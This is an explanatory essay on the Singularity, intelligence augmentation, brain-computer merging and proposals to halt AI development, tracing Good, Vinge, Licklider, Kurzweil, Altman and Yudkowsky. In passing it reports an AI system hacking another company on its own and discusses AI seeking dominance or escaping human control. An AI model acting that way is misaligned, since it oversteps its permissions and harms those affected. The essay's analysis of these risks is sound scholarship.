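# Intelligence augmentation and the Singularity: can human judgement keep pace with technology?

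## What the Singularity claim says

The Singularity is a predicted period in which greater-than-human intelligence drives change faster than people can foresee or steer. In mathematics and physics, a singularity is a point where a quantity becomes infinite and the usual equations stop working. Writers on technology borrowed the word for a point in history where ordinary forecasting would fail. Most of them expect artificial intelligence (AI) to bring it about, and some expect people with enhanced minds to contribute. A fair number of scientists and engineers don't expect a Singularity at all.

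The earliest known use of "singularity" in this connection goes back to a conversation between John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who helped to found game theory and modern computing, and his friend Stanislaw Ulam. Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, recalled discussing the accelerating progress of technology and changes in how people live, which seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. His account is a one-sentence paraphrase in a long memoir, and it does not make clear which of them chose the word. The remark does not concern superhuman minds, and the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), who did much to spread the term, took von Neumann to be thinking of ordinary progress. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge made superhuman intelligence essential to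 the idea.

The remark is von Neumann's impression of a trend, and his impressions of the future were not always right. Ulam says that most of von Neumann's guesses about the Second World War came true, but that he then thought another calamity extremely likely almost at once, and it did not happen.

### Good's argument

Von Neumann's remark does not explain why the acceleration should not level off. Alan Turing had suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" (Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*), and the British statistician I. J. Good worked out how this would happen. In an early version, Good (1962) imagined engineers who build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then pay many times more for one with that of a baby, and a little more again for "the baby Newton and better". They then teach the machine how it is made and ask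 it to design a larger and cheaper one.

The version that everyone cites came three years later, when Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, put the argument into a few lines. In steps it runs:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
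3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself.
4. Those machines could do the same in turn. The result would be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Step 3 assumes that since people built the first ultraintelligent machine, a better designer than people should be able to build a better one. But the definition in step 1 compares the machine with one person at a time, and large teams design computers. A machine cleverer than any single engineer might still be a worse designer than the team that made it, so step 3 follows only if "far" in the definition means far enough to surpass the whole team.

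Good answered one objection, which the computing pioneer B. V. Bowden had raised on British television in 1962. Bowden said there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for double the cost. He gave no derivation for the doubling.

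The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, quotes Good's passage but stops just before the proviso in step 5. Under that proviso, people would learn from the machine how to control it, so they would have to judge advice from something far cleverer than they are. Good was ambivalent about the outcome. He opened his paper by claiming that human survival depended on building such a machine early. To put a price on the machine, he first estimated that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world. He thought an ultraintelligent machine would be worth far more, "although the sign is uncertain", because it might give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely or make it redundant.

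Chalmers set the argument out as three premises, so an opponent has to say which one fails. He writes "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, for one as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. The premises are that there will be AI before long, that AI will lead soon after to AI+, and that AI+ will lead soon after to AI++. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", which include disasters, lack of inclination and active prevention, so a society that chose to stop developing AI would not refute him.

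The argument depends mostly on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The thesis could fail if intelligence has a ceiling, if returns diminish, or if more intelligent systems turn out not to be better designers. Chalmers adds that people care about an intelligence explosion because of the particular abilities they expect to come with it, and that an ability that does not amplify itself will grow only if it is correlated with one that does. This matters for human judgement because he suggests that intelligence may correlate rather well with the capacity to calculate but less well with the capacity for wisdom.

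*Three types of intelligence explosion*, a more recent paper from the research group Forethought, divides Good's loop into three by the kind of work that AI would have to take over: improving AI software, improving chip technology, and improving chip production. The software loop has the shortest delay, the time it takes to train a new model, and the chip production loop has the longest, because it requires building factories. An explosion might need only the software loop. If it needed all three, it would presumably start more slowly.

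### Three claims under one name

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the dangers of advanced AI, complained in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007) that people use the word "Singularity" for several separate ideas as if they were one. He sorted these ideas into schools, each with a modest core claim and a stronger one.

One school holds that technological change accelerates because new technology helps people develop more of it. On this view, anyone who expects the next fifty years to bring only as much change as the last fifty will expect too little. The strong version adds that progress follows curves smooth enough to predict when future inventions will arrive. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, is an example of acceleration without an unpredictable future or smarter minds. For decades it was fairly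 predictable, and companies could plan around it. The engineers who kept it going had better computers each time, but were no more intelligent than before.

Another school holds that the future becomes unpredictable once technology improves on human intelligence. In the strong version of this view, nobody can know what a smarter mind would do without being as smart. Yudkowsky uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. To know where it would move, you would have to play at its level. Yet Deep Blue designed no successor, and history did not speed up when it arrived. A weaker player who could not predict its next move could also predict with some confidence that it would beat him. This is a reason to doubt that smarter minds make the future *absolutely* unpredictable.

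Good's claim that intelligence feeds on itself does not depend on the designer being a machine. People with brain-computer interfaces (devices that read signals from the brain, or write them to it, without using muscles or senses) would probably use their extra intelligence to design better interfaces. In the strong version of the claim, each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and intelligence surges until it meets physical limits. But intelligence can also feed on itself without surging. Chalmers gives the case of a 10 per cent gain in intelligence that yields a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Change then slows down, and intelligence never rises more than about 21 per cent above where it started, a limit that is easy to calculate.

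Machine speed can grow explosively even if machine intelligence does not increase. Chalmers traces an argument for this to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose processor speed doubles with every two years of work by the designers, and the designers are themselves programs running on those processors. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, and the next takes six months, because each doubling also makes the designers work twice as fast. The total time never passes four years, however many doublings there are. Physical limits would stop the doublings long before speed became infinite, though perhaps not until it was well beyond human speed.

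Yudkowsky thinks the core claims support one another but the strong ones conflict. For example, someone who predicts what 2099 will be like by extending Moore's law past the arrival of superhuman AI assumes that we can foresee what minds smarter than ours will do, and that those minds will improve chips no faster than human engineers did.

Several people announced in 2026 that the Singularity was here. According to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), Altman did so in July, days after his company's technology had hacked another company on its own. Jack Clark's *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (2026), published in October, contains a speech he gave at a meeting of the International Monetary Fund. Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, thinks it is evident that we are in the early stages, and points to AI that works at the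 frontier of science, sometimes autonomously. The leaders described in Kahn's *Welcome to the singularity* (2026) say that AI now drives change too fast for humans to keep up.

That last statement concerns pace. Clark's evidence also bears on Good's loop, but only to the extent that the science makes AI better. None of it shows that the future has become unpredictable, and Clark himself makes a forecast when he advises his audience to expect significant and rapid change. Altman and Clark also help run companies that build the technology. Clark is open about this and calls himself both a narrator of events and an agent behind them.

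### When technology outpaces decisions

For anyone who hopes to steer technology, its speed matters only relative to decision-making capacity, which is the number of consequential choices a person or society can notice, think through, settle and carry out in a given time. Technology outpaces that capacity when new choices arrive faster than people can deal with them. If a parliament can settle ten such choices a year and twelve arrive, it will be ten behind after five years, and what companies and their customers do in the meantime will decide those ten. A society can also fall behind when few choices are waiting, if one decision takes longer than the situation lasts. For example, a rule that takes four years to pass may govern a product that is no longer sold.

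Face recognition shows which steps make regulation slow. First, somebody has to notice the danger that a company can identify strangers in photographs and build profiles of them. This takes time because, as Vincent Müller's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) describes it, the collection, sale and use of personal data are shrouded in secrecy. Debate follows, under pressure from business lobbies and from the secret services and other state agencies that rely on surveillance. Governments then decide whether to regulate. The European Union adopted the General Data Protection Regulation, while the United States and China, by Müller's account, preferred growth with less regulation. Finally, to have the rules enforced, a person with a complaint has to identify the legal entity responsible, prove what it did, perhaps prove intent, find a court that accepts jurisdiction, and get the court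 to enforce its decision.

These delays add up, and shortening one does not shorten the others. Smarter experts might spot a danger sooner and argue about it better, but the courts would still be slow.

Müller observes that serious policy efforts on nuclear power, cars and plastics usually came only after some damage was done. A country can cope with this when the damage is limited and the technology changes slowly enough for the lessons to still apply. If technology speeds up, as measurements of AI suggest it has, while noticing problems, debating them, and deciding on and enforcing rules take as long as ever, more damage can accumulate before each lesson takes effect. Not every new device needs a new policy decision, though, and fewer may be needed than it seems. Müller thinks that people who work in ethics and policy tend to overestimate the threat from a new technology and underestimate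 how much existing rules, such as product liability, already cover.

### Augmenting people and building AI

One response to a shortage of judgement is to make people better at it. Intelligence augmentation (IA), sometimes called "intelligence amplification", means improving people's ability to think and act through tools, brain interfaces, drugs or genetic changes. Augmentation leaves a person doing the judging, whereas AI puts the ability into a separate system that may then work without anyone. For example, a chess player who tries out sequences of moves on a computer before choosing one is using augmentation, while a program that plays the whole game is AI.

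Good expected augmentation to come before the ultraintelligent machine. Until somebody built one, he wrote, people and machines in a very close, "symbiotic" relationship would perhaps perform the best intellectual feats. He recalled that the mathematician M. H. A. Newman had suggested in 1946 that a mathematician might use an electronic computer as "rough paper". The machine was faster and more accurate, while the human had more imagination. But Good immediately weakened this division of labour. Much of what takes imagination in an amateur chess player is routine for a master, and a machine can take over routine. On that view, the human share of the work shrinks as the programs improve.

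The line between IA and AI is blurred in practice. A language model that lists objections for an official to weigh augments the official. If the official starts signing whatever it produces, the model is in effect making the decision, even though the software is the same. Chalmers lists genetic, pharmacological, surgical and educational ways to enhance a brain, along with implants and more sophisticated surroundings. He stipulates that a mind with non-biological parts counts as artificial, so a person with good enough implants would be a case of AI+. He suspects that any enhancement that keeps a biological core will be at best a first stage, because living tissue probably limits how fast such a mind can run and the brain's architecture may limit how well it can think.

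People disagree about whether technology will outrun human judgement and about what to do if it does. Some hold that people can take part in whatever comes by enhancing their abilities or merging with machines. Others reply that no enhancement could keep up and that AI development must wait. Some care less about intelligence than about wisdom, which they say must grow as fast as power. Sceptics expect no runaway progress and think technology will remain subject to human decisions.

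## The view that people can be amplified or merged with machines

The most hopeful answer to the problem of keeping pace with technology is that human ability can grow too. If tools can multiply how much people can think through, people might take part in the Singularity and help steer it. Ashby, Licklider and Engelbart set out this idea between 1956 and 1962, before Vinge used the word "Singularity", but they differed over how much of the thinking people should do themselves.

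### Ashby, Licklider and Engelbart

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956), in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, wrote that people had "built a civilization beyond our understanding" and that it was getting out of hand. He saw no point in looking for a genius to manage it, because intelligence tests found few people with an IQ over 150 and nobody over 200. Roman engineers who needed more power would have made the same mistake by trying to breed stronger slaves. The steam engine finally supplied that power. A workman's muscles give about a tenth of a horsepower, and with machines he can have a thousand, ten thousand times as much. Ashby worked out that an amplifier with the same ratio would let a person bring an IQ of a million to a problem. The figure is only an illustration, since an IQ score compares people with one another and means nothing on that scale.

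Ashby saw intelligence as selection. Even random noise can produce possible answers, but picking the right one is hard. A person can amplify their power of selection by choosing something else to do the selecting. Someone who decides between the only two plumbers he knows makes a one-bit choice. A secretary who then finds that plumber's number among 50,000 others in the directory makes a 15.6-bit choice, because 2 to the power of 15.6 is about 50,000.

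Ashby wanted to tackle social problems in the same way. People would choose the conditions, such as fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and more than £500 a year for every family. A machine connected to the economy would then keep changing it until all the conditions held and the result was stable. Ashby described a small device, the homeostat, that worked on this principle. It tried random settings, from about 300,000 combinations, until four needles came to rest in the middle. Its designer did not know in advance which combinations would succeed. With a machine like this, people would choose only the goals. Any society that met the conditions would count as a solution, including one that prevented violent crime by locking up most young men, unless someone had ruled that out.

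The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, proposed a closer partnership, in which the person goes on thinking throughout. In 1957 he recorded how he spent his working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. In one case he spent several hours putting the results of six experiments into comparable form, and then needed only a few seconds to find what he needed to know. He thought computers could do this preparation faster and more accurately, while people would set the goals, form hypotheses, judge the results and deal with rare situations that no program covered.

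Licklider's figure implies a limit that he did not calculate. If a computer did the 85 per cent instantly, he would finish his work in 15 per cent of the time, or between six and seven times as fast. A better computer could not improve on this, because the remaining time would be his own thinking. He admitted that one man's diary was an inadequate sample, but a similar limit holds for any share. If a person keeps a fraction *h* of the work, the partnership can be at most 1/*h* times as fast as the person alone. For the partnership to be a thousand times as fast, the person can keep at most a thousandth of the work.

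Licklider expected the partnership to be temporary. He conceded that machines would probably outdo the brain at most kinds of thinking eventually, but argued for partnership in the years before then. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking of military importance before 1980. That left perhaps 5 years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 might be 10 or 500.

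Douglas Engelbart, the engineer who later invented the computer mouse, shared Ashby's worry. He thought the complexity of human problems was growing faster than population or production. He set out a research programme in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) and published a shorter version as *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (1963). He treated a person and the language, tools and methods they have learned to use as a single unit of study, so in his view anyone who copes with modern life is already "augmented".

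This led Engelbart to expect large effects from small inventions. He imagined a writing machine that could copy and rearrange passages from old drafts, as word processors now do. Writers could put down thoughts in any order and sort them out later. They could then manage longer and more complicated trains of thought, and would find it worthwhile to keep files that had been too much trouble before. He wrote that no theory could predict how much better the whole system would work, so people would have to find out by experiment.

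### Vinge on the routes to superhuman intelligence

Vinge's 1993 essay connected this tradition to Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. Vinge named four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arise. In one, computers become superhumanly intelligent by themselves. In the other three, people are part of the result: a large computer network might "wake up" together with its users, the connection between a person and a computer might become so close that the user counts as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain.

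He thought augmentation was very likely an easier route than pure AI. "In humans, the hardest development problems have already been solved," he wrote, and he argued that building on the human mind should be easier than working out what it is and then building a machine to match. As a conjectural precedent, he cited the chemist A. G. Cairns-Smith's idea that biological life began as an adjunct to more primitive life based on crystals. The precedent is awkward for anyone who hopes people will stay involved, because in Cairns-Smith's theory life later did without the crystals.

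Companies trained language models on enormous amounts of human writing without first working out how people think, although Vinge's reasoning assumed that engineers would have to understand the mind before they could build one. AI has since advanced much faster than any method of changing the brain. Vinge was more accurate about mundane kinds of augmentation. He argued that every improvement in people's access to information already raised their intelligence in some sense, and that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any existing written intelligence test.

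His list of projects starts with work that computer scientists could do at once:

- programs that combine human intuition with computer search on problems that people usually leave to machines, and similar partnerships in art and in chess tournaments
- portable access to computers and networks
- decision support in which the user guides the program as much as the program informs the user
- local networks that make a team more effective than its members, with a new "Rules of Order" to keep the group's attention on the task and individual egos out of it
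- the internet, which he considered vastly underestimated

Portable computers and the internet, both on Vinge's list, have become part of ordinary life. He also thought that artificial limbs connected to nerves were a near-term step, and that even a slow direct link to the brain would help people after a stroke. He expected a fast link that added to the brain's existing paths to be far harder. Sticking a grid of receivers into an adult brain "certainly won't do it", he wrote. He suggested giving developing animal embryos access to simulated neural structures, so that the brain could grow up with them.

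Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind, and how far such projects could take a person depends on which kind they can produce. "Weak superhumanity" is a mind like ours that runs faster. At a million times human speed, it would live through a year in about half a minute. "Strong superhumanity" would also be qualitatively better. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of a dog's experience. If not, people who only think faster would likewise fail to reach the insights of a strongly superhuman AI. Licklider's division of labour gives a person speed, but Vinge hoped for more from very fast links between minds, which might let them copy and merge parts of themselves.

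He had also hoped that augmentation would be safer, since people would share in whatever happened, but he concluded that he could not be sure of it. Augmentation of individuals "creates a rather sinister elite", he wrote, because evolution has taught human beings to treat competition as deadly. A mind that engineers built from scratch might be much more benign. This is a serious objection to the merging view from someone sympathetic to it, although it leaves open whether the builders would manage to make the new mind benign.

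### Vinge's forecast and later talks

In 1993 Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based this on steady progress in hardware. At a workshop in 1992, most participants had expected computers to match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years (between 2002 and 2032). Greater-than-human intelligence did not arrive before 2005, and in December 2026 the end of Vinge's range is still four years away. Whether it has arrived since 2005 depends on the standard. In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) described creatures that surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension". No AI system does that yet, although Altman says that the Singularity has arrived and Clark says that it has begun.

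Vinge went back and forth on augmentation. In a talk at the Accelerating Change conference, he distinguished a "soft takeoff", in which the transition takes years, from a "hard takeoff", which might be over in less than 100 hours (Vinge, 2005). Rational planning for a hard takeoff would probably be impossible. He recommended augmentation as a way to aim for a soft takeoff. It could help researchers keep up with events for longer and give them some thoughtful control, though it might not slow events down. He now responded to the danger of an elite by proposing to do the research in public and let as many people as possible benefit. He said that humanity as a whole is already a greater-than-human source of wisdom.

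By 2010 he was more guarded. He kept the dates but said that extreme augmentation would not be especially safe if it came abruptly, since people are "naturally bloody-minded", though a gradual version might be. He noted that the human part of any network is limited to a few billion people, while the machine part can keep growing. Because people and their early enhancements are there first, they can keep up with early events and perhaps influence them. For the time after that, he suggested that machines might want to keep ordinary humans as a backup in case of disaster, which gives people a reason to expect survival but no say in what happens.

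### Kurzweil's law and dates

The inventor Ray Kurzweil has no such reservations. His book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) rests on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, a strong version of the view that technology speeds up its own development. According to this law, capability grows exponentially, and success attracts money that makes it grow faster still. Any single method follows an S-shaped curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, and then levelling off. When vacuum tubes stopped getting faster, transistors took over, and Kurzweil expects something to replace today's chips too. Joined end to end, these curves look like one smooth exponential. However, the law describes a past pattern, which will continue only if somebody finds the next method in time.

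Kurzweil derives dates from this pattern. He expects computers to pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation, by 2029. He expects non-biological computing capacity to exceed that of all living human brains by the early 2030s, and the Singularity to follow in 2045. Orf recounts in *Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina* (2026) that Kurzweil has forecast human-level AI for 2029 since 1999. That date once seemed wildly early but can now seem late. Diamandis (2026) reports in *Alignment, Containment, and Fear* that the historian Yuval Noah Harari calls it "so conservative".

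Kurzweil's forecasts about the brain have done less well. In 2005 he expected that robots tiny enough to travel inside the brain would scan it during the 2020s. Three years of the decade remain, and nobody has put such robots into a human brain. The neuroscientist David Linden objected that the spaces in the brain are too small for them. He also accused Kurzweil of confusing data about the brain, which might grow exponentially, with understanding, which grows only steadily.

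The unequal progress matters because Kurzweil's merger depends on these robots. He restated his case in 2024 in *The Singularity Is Nearer*. According to expanding.mind's outline of the book, he expects the robots to link the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, to computers in the cloud, which would add virtual neurons that the skull has no room for. AI would then be an extension of us rather than a rival. But by his own dates, AI reaches the human level in 2029, sixteen years before the Singularity. If an intelligence explosion follows soon after 2029, AI could be far ahead before most people have the means to merge with it. Kurzweil trusts that machines will reflect human values in the meantime because they will be part of human society, but that is no guarantee of good values, since criminals and tyrants are part of human society too.

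### The argument for merging

Others argue that people should merge with AI because the alternatives are worse. In his 2017 blog post *the merge*, Altman argued that superhuman AI will come unless we destroy ourselves first. He wrote that two species will come into conflict if both want to be dominant and only one can be, so it is safer to become one species. He called a merge "probably our best-case scenario". Otherwise, he thought, people might serve as a "biological bootloader" for AI, like the small program that starts a computer and is then no longer needed.

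Altman's argument depends on AI wanting dominance, which is open to dispute, and on the merge really turning two parties into one. He allowed that a merge might mean electrodes in the brain or everybody becoming close friends with a chatbot. Friends can still want different things, so the chatbot version would not remove the conflict. In a later post, *The Gentle Singularity*, he expected the merge to happen slowly, with at least some people deciding to "plug in" while many go on living much as before. His argument about two species would then apply to merged and unmerged people, with the merged forming an elite like the one Vinge described. Altman also has money at stake, since OpenAI led an investment in his brain-interface company, Merge Labs, in January 2026, according to the blog post *The Merge is a Business Plan* (2026).

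Elon Musk, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, has argued since about 2017 that the main constraint is the bandwidth between people and computers. People can take in a great deal through their eyes, but they send information out slowly, by speaking or by tapping with their thumbs. He argues that this output would be tiny compared with what a fast machine could process, so a faster connection would help people stay relevant.

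Pugnet (2026), in *Phase Lock*, builds a programme on what he too calls the bandwidth problem. As AI becomes more capable, people's ability to direct and understand it does not grow with it, and they still steer it with keyboards and screens. He distinguishes "alignment-by-control", which restrains AI from outside, from "alignment-by-integration", which connects it directly to human values and intentions. He thinks control can work for a few years but only integration can last. Brain-computer interfaces are supposed to help in several ways. The brain could serve as a blueprint for an aligned AI, and its signals could teach AI what people want, so that AI would not have to guess from what they write and do. The interface would also carry more information between mind and machine. Pugnet thinks all this has to happen before AI becomes too powerful to steer and people lose their chance to set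 the terms.

People often fail to put what they want into words, and a recording of the brain might pick up some of what they leave out. But a signal that shows what someone wants now does not show what they would want after thinking it over, and difficult decisions often depend on that difference. The argument from bandwidth has a similar gap, because a faster connection would save typing but leave reading and thinking as slow as before, unless the machine did those as well. A computer can already receive a 300-page report in a second, and its owner still needs a day to read it. Defenders of the idea can find some hope in Licklider, who called people "noisy, narrow-band devices" but pointed out that very many channels work at the same time inside the nervous system. An interface might one day use them, though nobody knows whether a person could think more that way.

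The newsletter essay *Humanity's Next Leap*, from Hyperdimensional, reaches the same conclusion by considering the alternative of limiting AI. Effective limits would require surveillance and coercion on an unprecedented scale, and the author suspects that humanity will accept the risks of AI instead. If so, it is hard to see how people will keep a collective grasp on the world without some fusion with machines. This is a reason to try fusion, but it doesn't show that fusion would preserve that grasp.

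### Has the person kept pace?

Kurzweil still stands by his dates of 2029 and 2045, and expects the merger to increase human intelligence as much as a millionfold, according to itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026). If the brain keeps working as it does now and the machine part supplies the rest, then at that upper figure the machine part would do as much thinking in one minute as the unaided person could in nearly two years. The combined system may well keep pace with technology, but it is much less clear that the person would.

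Because of the 1/*h* limit, a system in which every important decision has to wait for the brain can go only a little faster than the brain does. If decisions do not wait, the machine part makes them and the person finds out afterwards, or never. In 1960 Licklider called systems like this "humanly extended machines". Their operators mainly did whatever the engineers had found impossible to automate, and he did not count them as partnerships.

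One reply is that the person would still supply the aims. Vinge paraphrased a suggestion by the writer David Brin that computers might form a "neo-neocortex" and provide the processing power, while the organic part kept doing what people have always been good at, wanting things and setting goals. This would be a real form of control, the same one Ashby's amplifier offered. But people revise their aims when they see what the aims lead to. Someone who asks for less crime and then sees the prisons fill up may ask for something else. To do that, the person needs to understand what the machine is doing, and such understanding is scarce.

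A stronger reply is that most of what the brain does is already unconscious. When you recognise a friend in the street, you can't say how your visual system did it, but the recognition is still yours. A machine part's conclusions might be yours in the same way if it worked as smoothly and served your purposes as reliably as your own neurons do. Engelbart would add that language and writing have long been part of how people think, and I. J. Good's mathematician was still the author of a proof after using a computer as rough paper. But the comparison depends on the machine part being that reliable, and to make it so, its designers would have to solve the problem of getting AI to do what people want, which merging was supposed to make easier.

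Kurzweil's defence of merging with machines is more about survival than control. He thinks a person is an evolving pattern rather than a particular collection of molecules, and he expects implants to take over gradually, so there would be no moment at which the person ended and a machine began. Perhaps the result would still be the same person, but someone who handed over decisions gradually would end up with as little control as someone who handed them over all at once.

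Writers also disagree about whether people would survive being amplified or merged with machines. Vinge thought that a mind would have to keep growing to live indefinitely, and he asked "what fellow-feeling can it have with the soul that it was originally?" Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* argues that the outcome Altman considers good would itself be the extinction of our species. That claim depends on whether a merged being counts as human. Seth (2024), in *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement*, concludes that implants for enhancement raise fundamental questions about the conscious self and what people ought to be.

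Someone who wants to keep steering technology can leave those questions open and ask only whether the biological part could notice and stop the machine part's mistakes. A person with a slow brain and a fast implant would have to rely on the implant's reports of what it was doing, just as an official relies on reports from an outside AI. The implant might even be harder to check, because its suggestions could feel like the person's own thoughts.

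## The view that AI must wait for people

Others think people would lose any race with AI, however well they enhanced themselves, and that AI development has to stop until people catch up. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue for a halt in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They answer with a flat no on a companion web page titled *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, though they still think humanity should be enhancing people.

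### The cyborg horse

Yudkowsky and Soares compare people who hope to keep up with AI to engineers around 1908, when Ford brought out the Model T, who try to keep horses competitive by turning them into cyborgs. A cyborg horse could in principle be as fast as a racing car. But the engineers would have had fast cars long before they had fast cyborg horses, even if they had started on the horses twenty years before the first mass-market car. Car designers can pick any engine and material, whereas cyborg designers have to build around a living animal. Similarly, people who want to improve a brain must keep it alive and working throughout, and they may wait years to learn whether a change helped. AI developers can retrain a model from scratch and run as many copies as they have computers for.

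Over a short distance, a good racehorse could keep up with a Model T, which had a top speed of little more than 40 miles an hour. The car replaced horses because it didn't tire and Ford built about 15 million of them. Similarly, an enhanced person who could match an AI on any single problem might still fall behind, since the AI could work day and night in thousands of copies.

The comparison illustrates the claim but does not prove it. Someone who expects AI to level off near human ability can agree about the horses and still expect enhanced people to catch up.

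Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect brain-computer interfaces to let people keep up with AI. People can already take in the internet through screens, and the visual system is good at taking in words. To beat reading, an interface would have to fit new knowledge into a person's existing thoughts, beliefs and skills. As far as Yudkowsky and Soares know, scientists are still a long way from working out how the brain encodes these. Even if a person could download experiences and control ten computers by thought, an AI might do the same ten thousand times faster with a million computers.

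Yudkowsky and Soares point out that research on human enhancement might help AI first, because AI researchers could borrow ideas from a half-finished account of how the brain stores knowledge before biologists had turned it into anything that works in people. They therefore call enhancement a wonderful area of research but no substitute for halting work on AI. If that work were halted, enhanced people would not have to compete with a superintelligence, and they might find humanity a way out of the danger.

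### How much smarter people would have to be

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who studies ways to raise human intelligence, has set a target for this strategy: many people whose cognitive abilities are seven standard deviations above the mean, equivalent to an IQ of 205. If the bell curve holds that far out, about one person in a billion is six standard deviations above the mean, or roughly eight people alive today. About one in 800 billion would be seven above it, so finding even one would take the population of a hundred Earths. No test can check the curve at such extremes. These figures indicate how ambitious the target is, but they don't measure what such people could do.

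Benson-Tilsen sets it so high because he thinks steering the creation of human-level AI will probably require solving philosophical problems that today's population could not solve in the time available, which he puts at some decades. One such problem might be working out what people would want if they had thought it over. More researchers of ordinary brilliance might not help much, because a single hard idea is difficult to divide among many people. In 1999 Garry Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on each move over the internet, though he found it a very hard game. This gives some support to Benson-Tilsen's view, but it also suggests that a well-organised crowd can come close.

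He stops at seven standard deviations above the mean because changing how children come into being carries many risks, and he sees no need to go further. But he did not derive the number from the difficulty of the problem, which nobody knows how to measure. People at three might solve it with enough time, and people at seven might fail. He calls IQ a very imperfect stand-in for the abilities he wants, which include wisdom and judgement. People with very high IQs might also make the danger worse.

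The strategy takes a long time. Benson-Tilsen thinks only genetic changes made before birth could reach the target, so the people he hopes for must first grow up. If the first of them were born in 2031 and began research at 20, they would start work in 2051. He thinks there is probably time for this. But according to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), a paper from an AI policy research group, some experts think AI could fully take over AI research within a few years. If they are right, somebody would have to hold AI back for about two decades. Benson-Tilsen adds that a delay helps only if people can use it to work on a way out.

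### Whether anyone can hold AI back

Yudkowsky and Soares may be right that people cannot keep pace with AI, but it doesn't follow that anyone can stop it. If anything, the reasons they give make AI harder to stop, because a technology that improves quickly and is easy to copy offers a large reward to whoever carries on while others wait.

In his 1993 essay, Vernor Vinge argued that a ban would not stop progress, even if every government understood the danger and was terrified of it. The economic, military or even artistic advantage of each advance in automation is so great, he wrote, that forbidding such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". His argument holds only if an advance benefits whoever makes it, and if at least one capable party refuses to stop and nobody else can stop that party.

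An advance that its makers cannot control might not benefit them. Suppose that two companies gain 3 each if both hold back and 2 each if both race. If only one races, it gains 4 and the other gains 1. Each company then does better by racing, whatever the other does, as Vinge would expect. But suppose that a race, even by one company alone, may end in a disaster that leaves both with nothing. If the chance of disaster is one in two, a company that races alone gains only 2 on average, so it does better to hold back and gain 3, as long as the other also holds back. The same is true whenever the chance of disaster is above one in four.

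The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why an agreement would require the companies to hold roughly similar views of the danger and be able to check on each other. A company that puts the risk at one in ten would still expect 3.6 from racing alone, and would race. A company that fears the worst but doesn't trust its rival would also race, since its own restraint would not prevent the disaster. GovAI therefore recommends developing verification tools before anyone needs them.

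Checking compliance with a ban may be easier than Vinge supposed, because the most advanced AI depends on large data centres full of specialised chips, which few companies make. This advantage could shrink, because developers need less computing power to reach a given level of ability as software improves. A ban that relied on watching data centres would then have to cover ever smaller ones.

Restraint has worked in other fields, at least for a time. Many countries forbid editing embryos that are meant to become children, and after the scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had done it, a Chinese court sent him to prison. But a country that broke this ban would wait decades for any advantage, while an AI company can profit within months.

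Dario Amodei's version of Vinge's argument, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), matters most in practice because he runs Anthropic. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and he also cites AI's benefits and his belief that it can be built safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it couldn't be.

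The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a company that races to stay ahead, even to set a good example, makes its rivals race too. He also thinks Amodei answers his own objection about China. By Mowshowitz's account, Amodei accepts that the United States can slow China down in other ways and has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. If so, competition from rivals does not rule out waiting, though it limits how long one country can wait alone.

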